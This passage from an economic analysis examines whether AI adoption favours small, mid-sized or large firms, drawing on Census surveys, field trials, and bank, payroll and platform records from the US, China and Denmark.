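The trials measure what people or firms gain while most of their rivals lack the tool or the training. Suppose 100 similar firms share a market worth $10 million a year, so that each earns $100,000. Customers divide their spending in proportion to how attractive each firm's offer is:

revenue of a firm = $10 million × (its attractiveness ÷ total attractiveness of all firms)

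Each firm starts with an attractiveness of 1, and a course on AI raises it to 1.9.

| Firms that take the course | Revenue of each trained firm | Revenue of each untrained firm |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | $100,000 |
| 1 | $188,000 | $99,000 |
| 50 | $131,000 | $69,000 |
| 99 | $100,500 | $53,000 |
| All 100 | $100,000 | – |

A trained firm earns 1.9 times as much as an untrained one whether 1, 50 or 99 firms are trained, so an experiment comparing the two would give the same result each time. But as more firms take the course, the gain from taking it shrinks from 88 percent to almost nothing, and the loss from missing it grows from 1 percent to 47 percent. Once all firms have taken it, their market shares are the same as before any of them did.

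The startups in Kim, Kim and Koning's trial came from several continents and sold different things, so the treated ones probably took few customers from the control group. They are most like the single trained firm. The trial is a reasonable guide to what a startup gains by learning early, but not to how much of that gain it keeps once its competitors have learned the same thing. The example also assumes that customers spend a fixed amount. If AI lets firms offer products that were previously too expensive to make, total spending may rise and every firm could gain.

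New firms would also change the result. If startups need less capital, investors can fund more of them. At the average amount founders wanted in each group, $10 million would fund about 18 control startups or 30 treated ones. Some of the extra startups would take revenue from the others. An experiment with a fixed set of firms doesn't measure this effect.

Competition could be even harsher if firms that use the same AI make similar products. Dell'Acqua and colleagues found that proposals written with AI resembled one another more than those written without it. This mattered little at P&G, because the company could pick the best ones. Small firms with similar products would have to compete on price, so more of the gain from AI would go to their customers.

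None of the trials compares firms of different sizes. One studied people inside a giant company, and the other two studied very small businesses. A judge's score also cannot be converted into a share of sales. To show industry polarisation, an experiment would have to give the same AI to small, mid-sized and very large firms and find that the mid-sized ones gained least. The evidence that small teams can do more is also consistent with mid-sized firms gaining just as much.

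The trials were also short. The P&G employees worked on their proposals for one day, mostly with partners they did not know, and none of the products had to go on sale. The startup results cover ten weeks. Kim and colleagues registered survival six months after the programme as one of their main outcomes, but they published the revenue results in March 2026, before that date. The treated startups' lead might grow as they reinvest their earnings, or it might disappear as the control group discovers the same uses of AI.

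These estimates may also be out of date. The P&G trial tested AI from 2024 with people who had little practice using it, and Dell'Acqua and colleagues think the gains they measured may be a lower bound.

Researchers could measure the effect of competition by randomising whole markets. They could train every bakery in some towns, half of the bakeries in others and none in the rest, and then compare the towns. This would show how much trained bakeries gain, how much untrained ones lose, and whether any close. This design suits businesses with local customers but would be much harder to use for software. A startup in Nairobi and one in Berlin may sell to the same customers, so no part of the market would be free of trained competitors.

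## Which firms use AI: surveys by firm size

The US Census Bureau's Business Trends and Outlook Survey compares AI use across firms of different sizes, which the trials did not do. Every two weeks the Bureau asks about 200,000 businesses whether they have used AI in the last two weeks. The Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026) covers results up to 3 May 2026, when 37 percent of firms with 250 or more employees used AI, compared with 32 percent of those with 100 to 249 and under 20 percent of those with four or fewer. Use had grown since December among firms with at least 20 employees, but not significantly among smaller ones.

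Small firms have used AI more since then. Willison (2026), in *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”*, averaged the six surveys up to 4 October 2026 for each firm size. Each business gets the survey once every twelve weeks, so six consecutive surveys cover the whole sample.

| Employees | Share of firms that used AI |
|---|---|
| 1–4 | 23.3% |
| 5–9 | 21.1% |
| 10–19 | 22.1% |
| 20–49 | 23.8% |
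| 50–99 | 27.9% |
| 100–249 | 33.5% |
| 250 or more | 40.7% |

AI use barely changes with firm size below 50 employees and rises steadily above that. Medium-sized firms, which European statisticians define as those with 50 to 249 employees, use AI more than small firms and less than large ones. If AI use alone decided which firms gained customers, the largest firms would gain most and medium-sized firms would come second, so industries would become more concentrated, not polarised.

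The top size group includes both a manufacturer with 300 staff and Walmart. In information, professional services and finance, 50 to 60 percent of very large firms already used AI in the winter of 2025–26, so use probably keeps rising with size within that group.

### The dip among small employers

Firms with one to four employees use AI slightly more than firms with 5 to 19. Bonney, Breaux and colleagues (2026), in *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion*, a working paper based on the Census survey, call the pattern J-shaped. Poleg (2026), in *AI adoption by firm size*, describes a steady increase with size in data up to August. This fits the overall trend but misses the dip among firms with 5 to 19 employees.

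The dip is only about two percentage points, but it is probably not due to chance. The Bureau received about 20,000 responses per survey in late 2025, or roughly 120,000 over six surveys. If 10,000 of them came from firms with 5 to 9 employees, the margin of error for that group would be a little under one point. Non-response is a bigger worry, because only about one business in ten answered during the winter of 2025–26, and those that answered may differ from the rest.

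Some press reports give the dip much more weight. *Census Data Shows Smallest Firms Leading Small-Business AI Adoption* (Johnson, 2026) presented these figures as news from an April 2026 release: firms with one to four employees had the second-highest rate of AI use, at 5.8 percent, compared with 3 to 4 percent for most firms with 5 to 99. The figures come from the U.S. Census Bureau's *Is AI Use Increasing Among Small Businesses?* (2024) and cover September 2023 to August 2024. In the October 2026 averages, the smallest firms rank fifth of seven size groups.

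Johnson also applies the figures to people who work alone, but the survey covers only businesses with employees, which excludes freelancers without staff and pairs of partners who employ nobody. According to the popular version of the polarisation claim, these very small firms will flourish, but the main source on AI use by firm size has no data on them.

Age and industry may explain part of the dip. Allen (2026) points out in the Federal Reserve note *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* that younger firms tend to use AI more and are also more likely to be small. In May 2026, 39.7 percent of firms in the information sector used AI, compared with about 14 percent in retail, a wider gap than the one between the largest and smallest firms in October.

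### Why the older series cannot be joined to the new one

Until November 2025, the Census Bureau asked whether a business had used AI in "producing goods or services", a wording chosen to exclude simple tasks such as drafting emails. On 17 November it began to ask about AI in any business function. A bakery that used AI only to write its advertisements should have answered "no" in October and "yes" in December, even if its use of AI had not changed. Tabarrok (2026) notes in *AI and Employment* that the share of firms reporting AI use jumped from about 10 to about 18 percent.

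No single conversion factor could link the two series. Allen found that the new wording raised the rate by 159 percent (7.5 percentage points) in manufacturing but by only 47 percent (10.6 points) in professional services. Under the old question, firms with 1 to 49, 50 to 99 and 100 to 249 employees had similar rates. Under the new one, use rises more clearly with size, probably because larger firms have more departments in which someone might use AI outside production. Joining the two series would therefore make larger firms appear to pull ahead within weeks, solely because the question changed.

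The wording changed again on 19 October 2026. After an executive order, the Bureau now asks about "Super Intelligence or SI", and explains that this was formerly called AI. The new term has made little difference to the national share of firms that answer "yes", which was 24.6 percent in the last survey with the old term and 24.2 and 25.0 percent in the next two, according to Kent Applied's *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks* (2026). The share that answer that they do not know has risen from 10 to 11 percent in late 2025 to 13.9 percent, according to IBTimes UK's *More US Businesses Say They 'Do Not Know' Whether They Use AI* (2026), but nobody has established that the new term is the cause.

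### Steeper differences in Europe

AI use rises more sharply with firm size in the European Union than in the United States. In 2024, 41 percent of large EU firms used AI, compared with 21 percent of medium-sized and 11 percent of small ones, according to Eurostat figures in Inzonex's *State of AI Adoption in European Manufacturing 2026* (2026). Large firms were nearly four times as likely as small ones to use it, whereas in the American data for October 2026, firms with 250 or more employees are less than twice as likely to do so as firms with 10 to 49. The comparison is rough because the years and survey questions differ.

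Just over 13 percent of European firms with at least ten employees used AI in 2024 (Dell'Anna and Yilmaz 2025, *AI on the rise among European businesses*). *Firm Size and Sector Gaps in Enterprise AI Adoption* (2026) reports that the share reached 20 percent in 2025, and 26 percent in Germany. The German rate was 23 percent among firms with 10 to 49 employees and 57 percent among those with 250 or more. Eurostat leaves out firms with fewer than ten staff, so its figures cannot show whether Europe has the same dip. They do show that AI use is much more common among medium-sized firms than small ones, as in the United States.

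### Five answers for the same few months

Estimates of AI use in the United States in late 2025 range from about 6 to 78 percent.

| Source | What it counts | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Indeed Hiring Lab | Firms with at least one AI-related job advertisement | 5.7% |
| Census survey | Firms that use AI in a business function | 18% |
| Census survey, weighted by employment | Share of workers whose firm uses AI | 32% |
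| Real-Time Population Survey | Share of workers who use generative AI at work | 41% |
| Survey of Business Uncertainty, weighted by employment | Share of workers whose firm uses AI | 78% |

The two Census figures come from the same answers, but the first is the share of firms that use AI and the second is the share of workers whose employer uses it. Neither gives the share of employees who use AI themselves. If nine firms with 10 employees each do not use AI and one firm with 110 does, 10 percent of the firms use AI, but 55 percent of the workers have an employer that uses it. In the real economy, 57 percent of firms have fewer than five employees, while the 0.9 percent with 250 or more employ 56 percent of workers.

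Weighting the Census result by employment raises it by 14 points, less than a quarter of the 60-point gap between the 18 and 78 percent figures. This suggests that weighting is not the main cause of the gap, although Allen attributes most of it to one figure counting firms equally and the other giving large firms more weight. Other differences that Allen mentions probably matter more. The Survey of Business Uncertainty questions senior executives, who may feel pressure to report that their company uses AI. Census respondents may also assume that the survey asks only about substantial use.

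The job-advertisement measure exaggerates the gap between large and small firms, because a firm with a thousand advertisements has many more chances to mention AI than a firm with two. The job site Indeed ranked firms by how many jobs they advertised, and only 1.3 percent of the bottom third had posted one related to AI.

### One subscription or a rebuilt process

A similar problem affects the surveys. Suppose every employee in the country has a 5 percent chance of using AI at work, and a firm answers "yes" if anyone does. The share of firms with *n* employees that answer "yes" is then

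share = 1 − 0.95^*n*

If each employee had a 5 percent chance of using AI, independently of colleagues, and a survey counted a firm as a user when at least one employee used it, the survey would count 14 percent of firms with three employees, 30 percent of those with seven and 99 percent of those with a hundred. Large firms would appear to lead even though their staff were no more likely to use AI than anyone else's.

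The actual figures rise much less, from 23 to 41 percent, so respondents in large firms probably overlook or discount much scattered use. Firms with 20 to 49 employees have about ten times as many people who might try AI as firms with one to four, but are hardly more likely to report using it. An employee of a very small firm may therefore be more likely to use AI than an employee of a somewhat larger one, although owners of very small firms may also report lighter use.

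A firm that answers "yes" may also have anything from a single AI subscription to a process rebuilt around AI. If 40 percent of large firms use AI for 1 percent of their work, and 20 percent of small firms use it for 10 percent, the survey would show twice as much adoption among large firms. Yet AI would do five times as large a share of the work in the average small firm (2 percent, compared with 0.4 percent in the average large one).

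To learn more about how much firms use AI, the Bureau added questions about 15 business functions between November 2025 and February 2026. Bonney and colleagues found that 57 percent of firms using AI used it in three functions or fewer. The most common were sales and marketing (52 percent), strategy and business development (45 percent) and IT (41 percent). Distribution, production and sourcing were the least common, which means few firms had rebuilt the processes that make and move their products. Three functions may cover most of the office work in a four-person firm but only a small part of it in a multinational.

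Of the firms that use AI, 66 percent reported only augmentation, meaning that AI helped people with their tasks instead of taking the tasks over. About a quarter reported augmentation and also said that AI had replaced tasks or created new ones. Among the firms that had replaced any tasks, 71 percent had replaced only a small number.

Employees also use AI without any decision by their firm. Workers in 23 percent of firms used it for tasks such as writing and document analysis, while 18 percent of firms reported using it in a business function. Weighted by employment, the figures are 41 and 32 percent.

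Spending records avoid some of these problems because they show whether a firm pays for AI. According to the Ramp AI Index, more than half of the firms that use the spending platform Ramp paid for an AI product in September 2026. The FRED Blog's *Which businesses are using AI technology?* (2026), from the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis, reports that use is spreading fastest among large and medium-sized companies, while small ones lag. This agrees with the Census data on medium-sized firms. But Ramp's customers may be keener on new software than the average business, and the index leaves out free tools and AI built into other programs. It also counts a firm that pays for one account the same as a firm that runs its customer service on AI.

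Better measures would record how much of a firm's work involves AI. The UK government's latest survey, *Artificial intelligence adoption research 2026* (Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade, 2026), comes closer to this by including questions on the percentage of staff who use AI, how often they use it and how much the firm spends on it.

### Wide use, small effects

Executives report widespread use of AI but few results so far. *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) surveyed senior executives at nearly 6,000 firms in the United States, the United Kingdom, Germany and Australia between November 2025 and January 2026. On average, 69 percent of firms used AI. Larger, more productive and higher-paying firms were more likely to use it, and older firms were less likely. Over two-thirds of the executives used AI themselves, but for an average of only 1.5 hours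 a week.

When asked about the past three years, 89 percent of executives said AI had not affected their firm's sales per employee, and more than 90 percent said it had not affected the number of staff. Since 69 percent of firms use AI, at least 58 percent of all firms, or more than four in five users, used it without seeing an effect on sales per employee. In the Census survey, 95.7 percent of firms also reported no effect on employment, and answers were similar across firm sizes.

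Large firms' higher rate of AI use therefore did not mean that they had gained much from it by early 2026. Over the next three years, the executives expected AI to raise productivity by 1.4 percent and output by 0.8 percent, and to cut employment by 0.7 percent. Those at larger firms expected greater productivity gains and deeper job cuts. If they are right, AI will widen the productivity gap between large firms and the rest. Executives know their own plans best, but forecasts are weaker evidence than results. American employees who answered the same questions expected AI to increase employment at their firms by 0.5 percent.

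## What happened in small firms and startups that adopted AI

Executives may overlook an effect worth a few percent of sales or attribute it to something else. Bank transactions, wage registers and online platform logs track a firm's sales or staff month by month without relying on managers' judgement. Several research teams have used such records to follow firms, most of them small, before and after they adopted AI. The firms' sales generally rose compared with those of similar firms, but the evidence on their staff is mixed.

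### Why adopters are hard to compare

The firms in these records chose whether to use AI, and those that did differ from the rest. They tend to be larger, as the surveys showed, and Pulito, Pytlikova and colleagues (2026) found in *Who Adopts AI?* that Danish adopters also tend to have better digital infrastructure. Ambition probably matters too, but it is harder to measure. Suppose 50 of 100 firms have ambitious owners and grow by 10 percent a year, while the other 50 have cautious owners and grow by 2 percent. If 40 of the ambitious firms and 10 of the cautious ones buy AI, and it has no effect, the buyers still grow by 8.4 percent on average and the others by 3.6 percent.

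Most of these researchers therefore compare changes instead of levels, a method called difference-in-differences:

effect = (adopters after − adopters before) − (non-adopters after − non-adopters before)

Comparing the change in adopters with the change in non-adopters cancels any fixed gap between the two groups. The result is still wrong if adopters would have grown faster anyway, so researchers check that both groups followed similar trends before adoption. That check cannot detect plans that change when the firm adopts AI. An owner who decides in May to double the business may buy AI, extra stock and advertising in the same week, and the estimated effect of AI would then include the effects of the stock and advertising.

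### A $14 subscription on a Chinese shopping platform

The largest gains come from a Chinese e-commerce platform that built generative AI into the software its sellers already used to run their shops. In terms of the earlier example, the platform is a vendor that pays the fixed cost. It develops the AI models, combines its own data with each seller's, and charges 99 renminbi (about $14) a month after a free first month. From April 2024 the system produced pictures, videos and titles for product listings. From July it also wrote daily performance reports, suggested products and suppliers, and helped with customer service.

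Barwick, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *AI as Shared Business Infrastructure*, matched sellers that adopted the AI system with similar sellers that did not. They had records of each firm's AI requests and monthly sales from October 2023 to July 2025, so they could observe adoption directly. Among sellers with annual sales below 5 million renminbi (about $700,000), adoption raised monthly sales by 51.6 percent. The number of orders rose by 47.0 percent, so the average order grew by about 3 percent. Adopters reached more customers and updated their products faster. Instrumental-variable estimates are consistent with these results.

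The smallest sellers had the largest proportional gains. Barwick and colleagues' model allows for either weak or capable sellers to gain more. A shared tool partly duplicates what a capable seller already has, which favours weak sellers, but a capable seller may also get more out of the tool. On this platform the first effect was stronger. In the Kenyan trial, an AI adviser helped strong businesses and harmed weak ones. The two groups received similar advice but acted on different parts of it. The platform's AI did more of the work itself, so weak sellers had fewer chances to choose badly.

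Proportional gains are the right measure for changes in market share, but a large proportional gain can be little money for a tiny shop. If one shop's monthly revenue rises from 10,000 to 17,000 renminbi (70 percent) and another's from 300,000 to 420,000 (40 percent), the smaller shop's share of their combined sales rises from 3.2 to 3.9 percent, but the larger shop adds seventeen times as much revenue. The main estimates exclude sellers above 5 million renminbi, so they compare very small firms with small ones, and neither with mid-sized firms.

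The study also offers evidence on whether gains last once rivals have the same tool. Barwick and colleagues found that sales by existing firms, the number of new sellers and the number of new products all rose more in product categories where good matches between buyers and sellers had been harder to find. They conclude that AI expanded these markets rather than just moving sales from non-adopters to adopters. Some of the extra spending may still have come from other platforms or ordinary shops, which the platform's records don't cover.

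The 51.6 percent rise in monthly sales that Barwick and colleagues found is hard to reconcile with randomised evidence. *Generative AI and Sales Productivity* (2025) reports field experiments with AI in seven parts of an online retail platform's business. AI raised sales in four of them, and together those four would add an estimated $4.6 to $5.2 a year per consumer, about 6 percent of one year's growth in worldwide e-commerce revenue per user. The experiments were short, and they measured the platform's sales per consumer, whereas Barwick and colleagues measured each seller's total sales. A seller can also grow by taking customers from other sellers on the platform, which adds nothing to the platform's sales per consumer. Even so, the gap is large enough to suggest that some of the 51.6 percent rise reflects owners who adopted AI when they were already planning to grow.

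### Young firms gained and older ones did not

Among American small businesses, the gains were much smaller and depended on the firm's age. *Scaling up* (JPMorganChase Institute, 2026) used bank transactions from about 124,000 of them to compare firms that paid for AI month after month with firms that had tried it but did not use it regularly. In their first year, regular users took in about $47,000 more than the firms that had only tried AI, or about 4 percent of the $1.2 million they had averaged the year before (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Small businesses using AI made $47,000 more in a year, JPMorganChase finds*).

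| Age of firm | Revenue of regular AI users, relative to the comparison group, in months 13–18 |
|---|---|
| Three years or younger | 6.1% higher |
| Four to seven years | 7.3% higher |
| Eight years or older | No statistically significant difference |

Expenses rose by about $31,000, and a larger share of card spending went to software and digital marketing. The businesses grew, but their profit margins hardly changed.

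Every firm in the comparison had at least tried AI, so the Institute avoided comparing curious owners with uninterested ones. But success may cause regular use as well as result from it, because a firm that sees AI bring in customers keeps paying for it, and a firm that runs short of cash cancels its subscriptions. That would inflate the measured gain for firms of all ages. It does not easily explain why the gain disappears at eight years, unless older firms keep subscriptions out of habit.

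Payroll records suggest an effect of similar size. Gusto's *The Reality of AI's Impact on Small Businesses* reports that firms that became more exposed to AI had 2.2 percent more revenue six months later, about $53,800 a year for a typical firm, and slightly more staff. But exposure is a weaker measure of adoption than payment, and Gusto sells payroll software to small firms.

Younger firms also start using AI sooner. In the month they opened, 6.5 percent of firms founded in 2025 were paying for AI, compared with 1.2 percent of those founded in 2019. The 2025 firms took about six months to reach 10 percent, and the 2019 firms took more than six years. Much of that difference arises because ChatGPT came out more than three years after the 2019 firms opened. JPMorganChase's *Understanding the use of AI among small businesses* (2026), the earlier report in the series, also covers people who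 work alone, whom the Census survey leaves out. One-person businesses feature often in the popular claim, but they were less likely to pay for AI than small businesses with employees, at 15.3 percent against 26.1 percent by December 2025.

Chi Mac, who co-wrote the report on revenue, suggested to Lichtenberg that established processes make AI harder for older firms to integrate, and that some lack the staff to do it. She called this a hypothesis because it cannot be tested with bank data. Lichtenberg compares the difficulty with electrification. Factory owners who replaced a steam engine with an electric motor but kept the old layout gained little, and American manufacturing productivity began to grow rapidly only in the 1920s, about four decades after the first power stations opened.

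For *The Rise of Industrial AI in America* (2025), McElheran, Yang and colleagues worked with the US Census Bureau to survey manufacturers, including older firms, about AI in 2017 and 2021. The survey covered industrial AI that predated chatbots, such as machine vision and predictive maintenance. The researchers measured AI use with an index of how many functions and technologies in a plant rely on it. Plants one standard deviation higher on the index had 1.33 percent lower total factor productivity, which is output relative to labour, equipment and all other inputs. In separate data on about 55,000 manufacturing firms between 2012 and 2017, the loss was about 2 percent.

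The estimated loss rises to about 44 percent with an instrumental variable, which was whether the plant manager named a lack of AI expertise as a barrier to adoption. A loss of that size would wipe out the average plant's profit. The estimate applies only to plants whose adoption depended on having that expertise, about 3 percent of the sample, and McElheran and colleagues warn against applying it to digitally advanced plants. They find a loss with every method, but the smaller figures are a better guide to a typical manufacturer.

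Most of the productivity loss was at plants at least 25 years old. These plants tended to drop management practices that had worked, such as having front-line workers review performance figures and know the production targets. McElheran and colleagues calculate that dropping these practices explains about half of the loss at older plants. After they allowed for age, the estimated effect of AI on the youngest firms was positive.

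Manufacturers that adopted AI had losses first and growth later. Those that used AI in 2017 and were still in business in 2021 had grown faster in sales, staff and labour productivity than other manufacturers, and younger firms gained most. This comparison leaves out firms that adopted AI and failed, so it overstates the growth a manufacturer adopting AI could expect. If the pattern in the JPMorganChase Institute's data has the same cause, some of the older small businesses may gain after the 18 months that the Institute observed.

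McElheran and colleagues reason that if every firm suffered the same early loss, large established firms would recover sooner because of their scale, and industries would become more concentrated. If older firms suffer more, AI could reduce concentration in the long run. Large firms have some protection, though. Plants that did not use AI had about 40 percent higher labour productivity if other plants in the same company did, although this is again an instrumental-variable estimate and probably too large. A thirty-year-old manufacturer with one plant has neither the flexibility of a startup nor sister plants to learn from. Many mid-sized manufacturers probably fit that description, which is a reason to expect them to lose ground to both startups and larger firms, but McElheran and colleagues did not test for this.

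### Small Danish firms hired fewer people

Denmark is one of the few countries where researchers can identify firms that first used AI in 2023 and follow their payrolls every month. Statistics Denmark kept asking firms about AI in 2022, when the European Union's statistical office dropped the question, and a register records every wage payment in the country. *AI Adoption and Firm Size* (Bonin, Darougheh and Kuchler, 2026), a working paper from the Danish central bank, links the survey answers to the register.

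Because adopters were larger than other firms and employed more people in jobs exposed to AI, the researchers compared each firm's employment with its own earlier trend rather than comparing staff numbers directly. They estimated the trend from 2021 and 2022, extended it, and measured how far actual employment differed from it. They then compared these gaps between adopters and non-adopters in the same industry. Adopters' employment was 6 percent further below trend than non-adopters' after two years, and 11 percent further below by late 2025.

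The whole gap came from adopters with fewer than 100 full-time staff, whose headcount fell about 15 percent below its own trend, while larger adopters stayed on trend. A firm can fall below trend without shrinking. For example, a firm with 50 staff that had been growing by 5 percent a year would have 58 after three years if it stayed on trend. At 15 percent below that, it would have 49, almost the same as when it started.

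Hiring fell at small firms that adopted AI, but departures did not rise. The number of employees with less than two years at the firm fell about a quarter below trend. Employment at these firms was 25 percent below trend in occupations exposed to AI and 7 percent below trend in other occupations. Young university graduates were the most affected. Wages did not change. Larger adopters also moved jobs out of exposed occupations, but they added enough staff elsewhere to keep total employment on trend.

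The slowdown also varied among small adopters. The fastest-growing ones added staff as quickly as the fastest-growing non-adopters, and the gap appeared at the median and below. Apparently, small adopters with rapidly rising demand still hired, while ordinary ones stopped replacing people who left or delayed their next hire.

Bonin and colleagues make no causal claim, because they think firms probably decide on AI and staffing together, as parts of one strategy. The straight-line trend they use for comparison may also be too steep, because 2021 and 2022 were years of rapid recovery from the pandemic. If the firms that later adopted AI hired unusually fast in those years, they would have fallen below the trend even without AI. The estimates also depend on the method. In June 2026, in slides titled *Prompting Change*, Bonin, Darougheh and Kuchler (2026) put the average shortfall after two years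 at about 8 percent, and at about 14 percent when they gave more weight to non-adopters that resembled the adopters. All the estimates showed a shortfall, and monthly wage records are about as accurate as employment data get, so this is the strongest evidence so far on staffing in ordinary small firms.

An earlier Danish study, Humlum and Vestergaard's *Still Waters, Rapid Currents*, found nothing comparable. It linked surveys of 25,000 workers in 11 highly exposed occupations to official records up to December 2024, and found no change in earnings or hours for workers who used chatbots or at firms that adopted them. Timing may explain part of the difference, because the gap in Bonin and colleagues' data almost doubled after that date. Another possible reason is that a firm can stop recruiting without changing the pay or hours of its existing staff.

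The same point helps explain why nine in ten executives told Yotzov and colleagues that AI had not affected employment at their firm. Nobody loses a job when a firm of 50 leaves a vacancy unfilled, and an owner who never advertised the job may not connect the decision with AI.

### More sales, fewer people

A small firm can increase sales while hiring more slowly if AI lets it serve more customers with the same staff. After sellers on the Chinese platform adopted AI, they spent less staff time on each order but handled 47 percent more orders, so their total staff time fell only if the time per order dropped by more than 32 percent. The effect on headcount therefore depends on how fast sales grow, and sales grew far more on that platform than among American small businesses.

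No single dataset shows the same firms employing fewer people while maintaining their sales. If the small Danish adopters had kept their sales on trend with 15 percent fewer people, their sales per employee would be about 18 percent higher than expected, a very large gain in three years. *AI Adoption, Productivity and Employment* (Aldasoro, Gambacorta and colleagues, 2026) estimates that AI raised labour productivity by only 4 percent at firms in the European Union, with no adverse effect on employment. The study used data on more than 12,000 European and American firms, and predicted each European firm's use of AI from the adoption rates of similar American firms. The Danish firms' sales may therefore have fallen below trend as well. About half of the Danish adopters also said that AI had not yet been profitable.

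American spending records contradict the Danish result more directly. In *A New Look at AI's Impact on Jobs*, Kharazian, Simon and Stevens (2026) linked the payments of 21,559 firms that use Ramp to employment histories from online professional profiles. They counted a firm as an adopter once it spent at least $100 a month on AI for three consecutive months, and compared adopters with firms that adopted later. Over the two years after adoption, the top third of adopters by AI spending per employee had 10.2 percent more staff than the comparison group and 12 percent more entry-level staff. Headcount at the other adopters did not detectably change.

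| Source | Firms | Sales or productivity | Staff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Barwick and colleagues | Online sellers in China with sales under 5 million renminbi | Sales up 51.6% | Less time per order |
| JPMorganChase Institute | US small businesses that pay for AI regularly | Revenue up about 4% | – |
| Gusto | US small businesses more exposed to AI | Revenue up 2.2% | Slightly more |
| Aldasoro and colleagues | Firms in the European Union | Output per worker up 4% | No fall |
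| Bonin and colleagues | Danish adopters with fewer than 100 staff | – | 15% below trend |
| Kharazian and colleagues | US firms that spend heavily on AI | – | Up 10.2% |

The two studies that disagree most sharply cover different kinds of firm. Ramp's customers lean towards technology, and the gains in staff were concentrated in the information sector. Adopters were already larger and growing faster than other firms. A software startup that has just raised money might buy a lot of AI and hire engineers in the same quarter without the AI causing the hiring. Comparing early adopters with later ones only partly solves this problem, because firms may adopt AI when they receive funding. Two of the Ramp study's three researchers work for Ramp. Bonin and colleagues used a representative official survey, so their result is the better guide to an ordinary small firm such as an accountant or a wholesaler.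 The Ramp figures are more useful for firms that are expanding quickly.

AI seems to have let ordinary small firms sell slightly more without adding staff, while a minority of fast-growing firms used it and kept hiring. If this continues, fewer small firms will become mid-sized by headcount, though some may do so by sales. Mid-sized firms fall on both sides of the Danish dividing line of 100 staff.

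### Startups built around AI

Startups that began with AI have no old processes to replace, and they are smaller from the outset. Kim and Koning (2026), in *AI-Native Firms*, studied startups that joined Y Combinator, an American accelerator, between 2020 and 2024, and a wider group of American startups that first raised venture capital in the same years. They used workforce records to compare the startups they classified as AI-native with others from the same industry and cohort. The AI-native startups had 25 percent fewer staff but comparable valuations. Their share of engineers was 13 percent larger, and their shares of managers and entry-level workers were each about 15 percent smaller.

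HCAMag's *Will AI-native firms require fewer workers?* gives further figures from the full paper. Among nearly 2,900 Y Combinator firms, AI startups had about 13 workers on average, compared with 42 at the others. The adjusted gap of 25 percent would bring a firm of 42 down only to about 32, so most of the raw gap comes from differences in industry and founding date. In the wider sample the adjusted gap was 12 percent, which is a safer figure for venture-backed startups in general because the 25 percent comes from one selective accelerator.

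Valuation per employee in the wider sample was 76 percent higher at AI startups. Having 12 percent fewer staff would explain a gap of only about 14 percent, so investors also valued these companies more highly as a whole. Valuations reflect the future profits investors expect, at a time of great enthusiasm for AI, and may have little to do with what the staff currently produce. Evidence on sales per employee would be more convincing.

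Kim and Koning separate two ways AI could make a startup smaller. Staff can use AI tools to work faster, or the company can build AI into what it sells. Job advertisements from AI-native firms named tools such as the coding assistants Cursor and GitHub Copilot 2.6 times as often as those from other firms, but naming them did not predict a smaller headcount once Kim and Koning allowed for other differences. Similarly, founders in the startup trial who learned to use AI in more parts of their work did not plan to hire fewer people. Kim and Koning did find that firms that built AI into their product had about ten fewer staff than comparable firms.

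The difference is largest in services such as healthcare and media, where AI-native firms had about 30 percent of the staff of their peers. A conventional tutoring company needs more tutors as it gains pupils, but a company that sells an AI tutor pays for more computing instead. Its team is small more because its product is different than because its staff work faster. An established tutoring company would have to change what it sells to get the same result, because giving its tutors a chatbot would not be enough. This may partly explain why older firms gain less.

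Managers are a smaller share of staff partly because the firms are smaller, since a team of ten needs little supervision. The hierarchies were also about half a seniority level flatter. The people these firms hire tend to be senior, educated at elite universities and based in Silicon Valley, according to The Next Web's *AI-native startups hire fewer juniors and more elites, Harvard study finds*. Such people are scarce and expensive. The evidence therefore gives more support to the claim that a small team of unusually qualified people can do the work of a larger one than to the claim that any small team can. Kim and Koning describe their results as correlations. Founders who prefer small teams may also be more likely to build AI products.

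### More new firms, and smaller ones

AI could also change industries by drawing in people who would not otherwise have started a business. *Prompted to Start* (Bena, Bian and Giannetti, 2026) ranks American industries by how many of their workers' tasks people were already giving to Claude, Anthropic's AI assistant. It compares the most and least exposed industries before and after generative AI became widely available in late 2022. Startup formation rose by 20 percent more in the most exposed industries. The difference was statistically significant from the first quarter of 2023 and grew afterwards. Many of the new firms opened in places with little venture capital. A growing share sold new AI products, while others used AI mainly to run their operations.

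Their ranking of industries agrees fairly well with two rankings built in other ways, so it probably does not depend on who uses Claude. It is harder to rule out that the exposed industries, which rely heavily on office and software work, might have attracted more founders after 2022 for reasons other than AI. Bena and colleagues found that founders came from expanding companies and did not take pay cuts, which counts against the idea that redundancies pushed them into business.

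New firms in exposed industries entered with about 25 percent fewer employees, yet total employment in new firms in those industries rose by 7 percent. These figures are inconsistent if they describe the same firms, because 20 percent more firms with 25 percent fewer staff each would employ 10 percent fewer people. They probably differ because they come from different data. The employment total covers all firms up to a year old in official records, while the data on individual startups come from Crunchbase, a database of innovative companies whose teams may have shrunk more than those of new firms generally. Bena and colleagues also cite work by Gupta and colleagues on existing high-growth startups, which found that exposed firms cut their workforce by 3 percent while growing and raising money faster.

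*AI as "Co-founder"* (2025) compares areas of about five square kilometres in China before and after the release of ChatGPT. In areas with more AI expertise, about five more firms entered each quarter than in other areas. Entry by small firms rose by about eight, while entry by large firms fell. The paper attributes this to AI taking over some of the management work that new firms once had to hire for, so founders who would have started with a large team now start with a small one.

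This result is close to what the polarisation claim predicts for the small end of an industry, but its timing makes it hard to attribute to AI. China lifted most of its pandemic restrictions in December 2022, weeks after ChatGPT appeared, and areas with many AI patents may have recovered differently from the rest. Counts of new firms also don't show how long the firms last or how much they sell. A thousand extra two-person firms that close within three years, or that sell very little, would raise the entry figures without taking a noticeable share of sales from other firms.

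## Has AI raised market concentration?

The leading firms' shares of sales show who ends up with the customers, which counts of new firms do not. American industries that invested more in AI became more concentrated between 2010 and 2018, but the link disappeared between 2019 and 2025. AI may have spread to smaller firms, or the usual measure of AI investment may have become unreliable.

### AI investment in the 2010s

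No comprehensive records exist of which firms used AI in the 2010s, so Babina, Fedyk and colleagues (2024), in *Artificial intelligence, firm growth, and product innovation*, counted the people firms employed to work on it. They searched 180 million job advertisements for skills that tend to appear alongside machine learning, computer vision and natural language processing (software that handles human language). They then looked for the most AI-related of these skills in the job histories of 535 million people to calculate the share of AI workers at each US listed company outside the technology sector.

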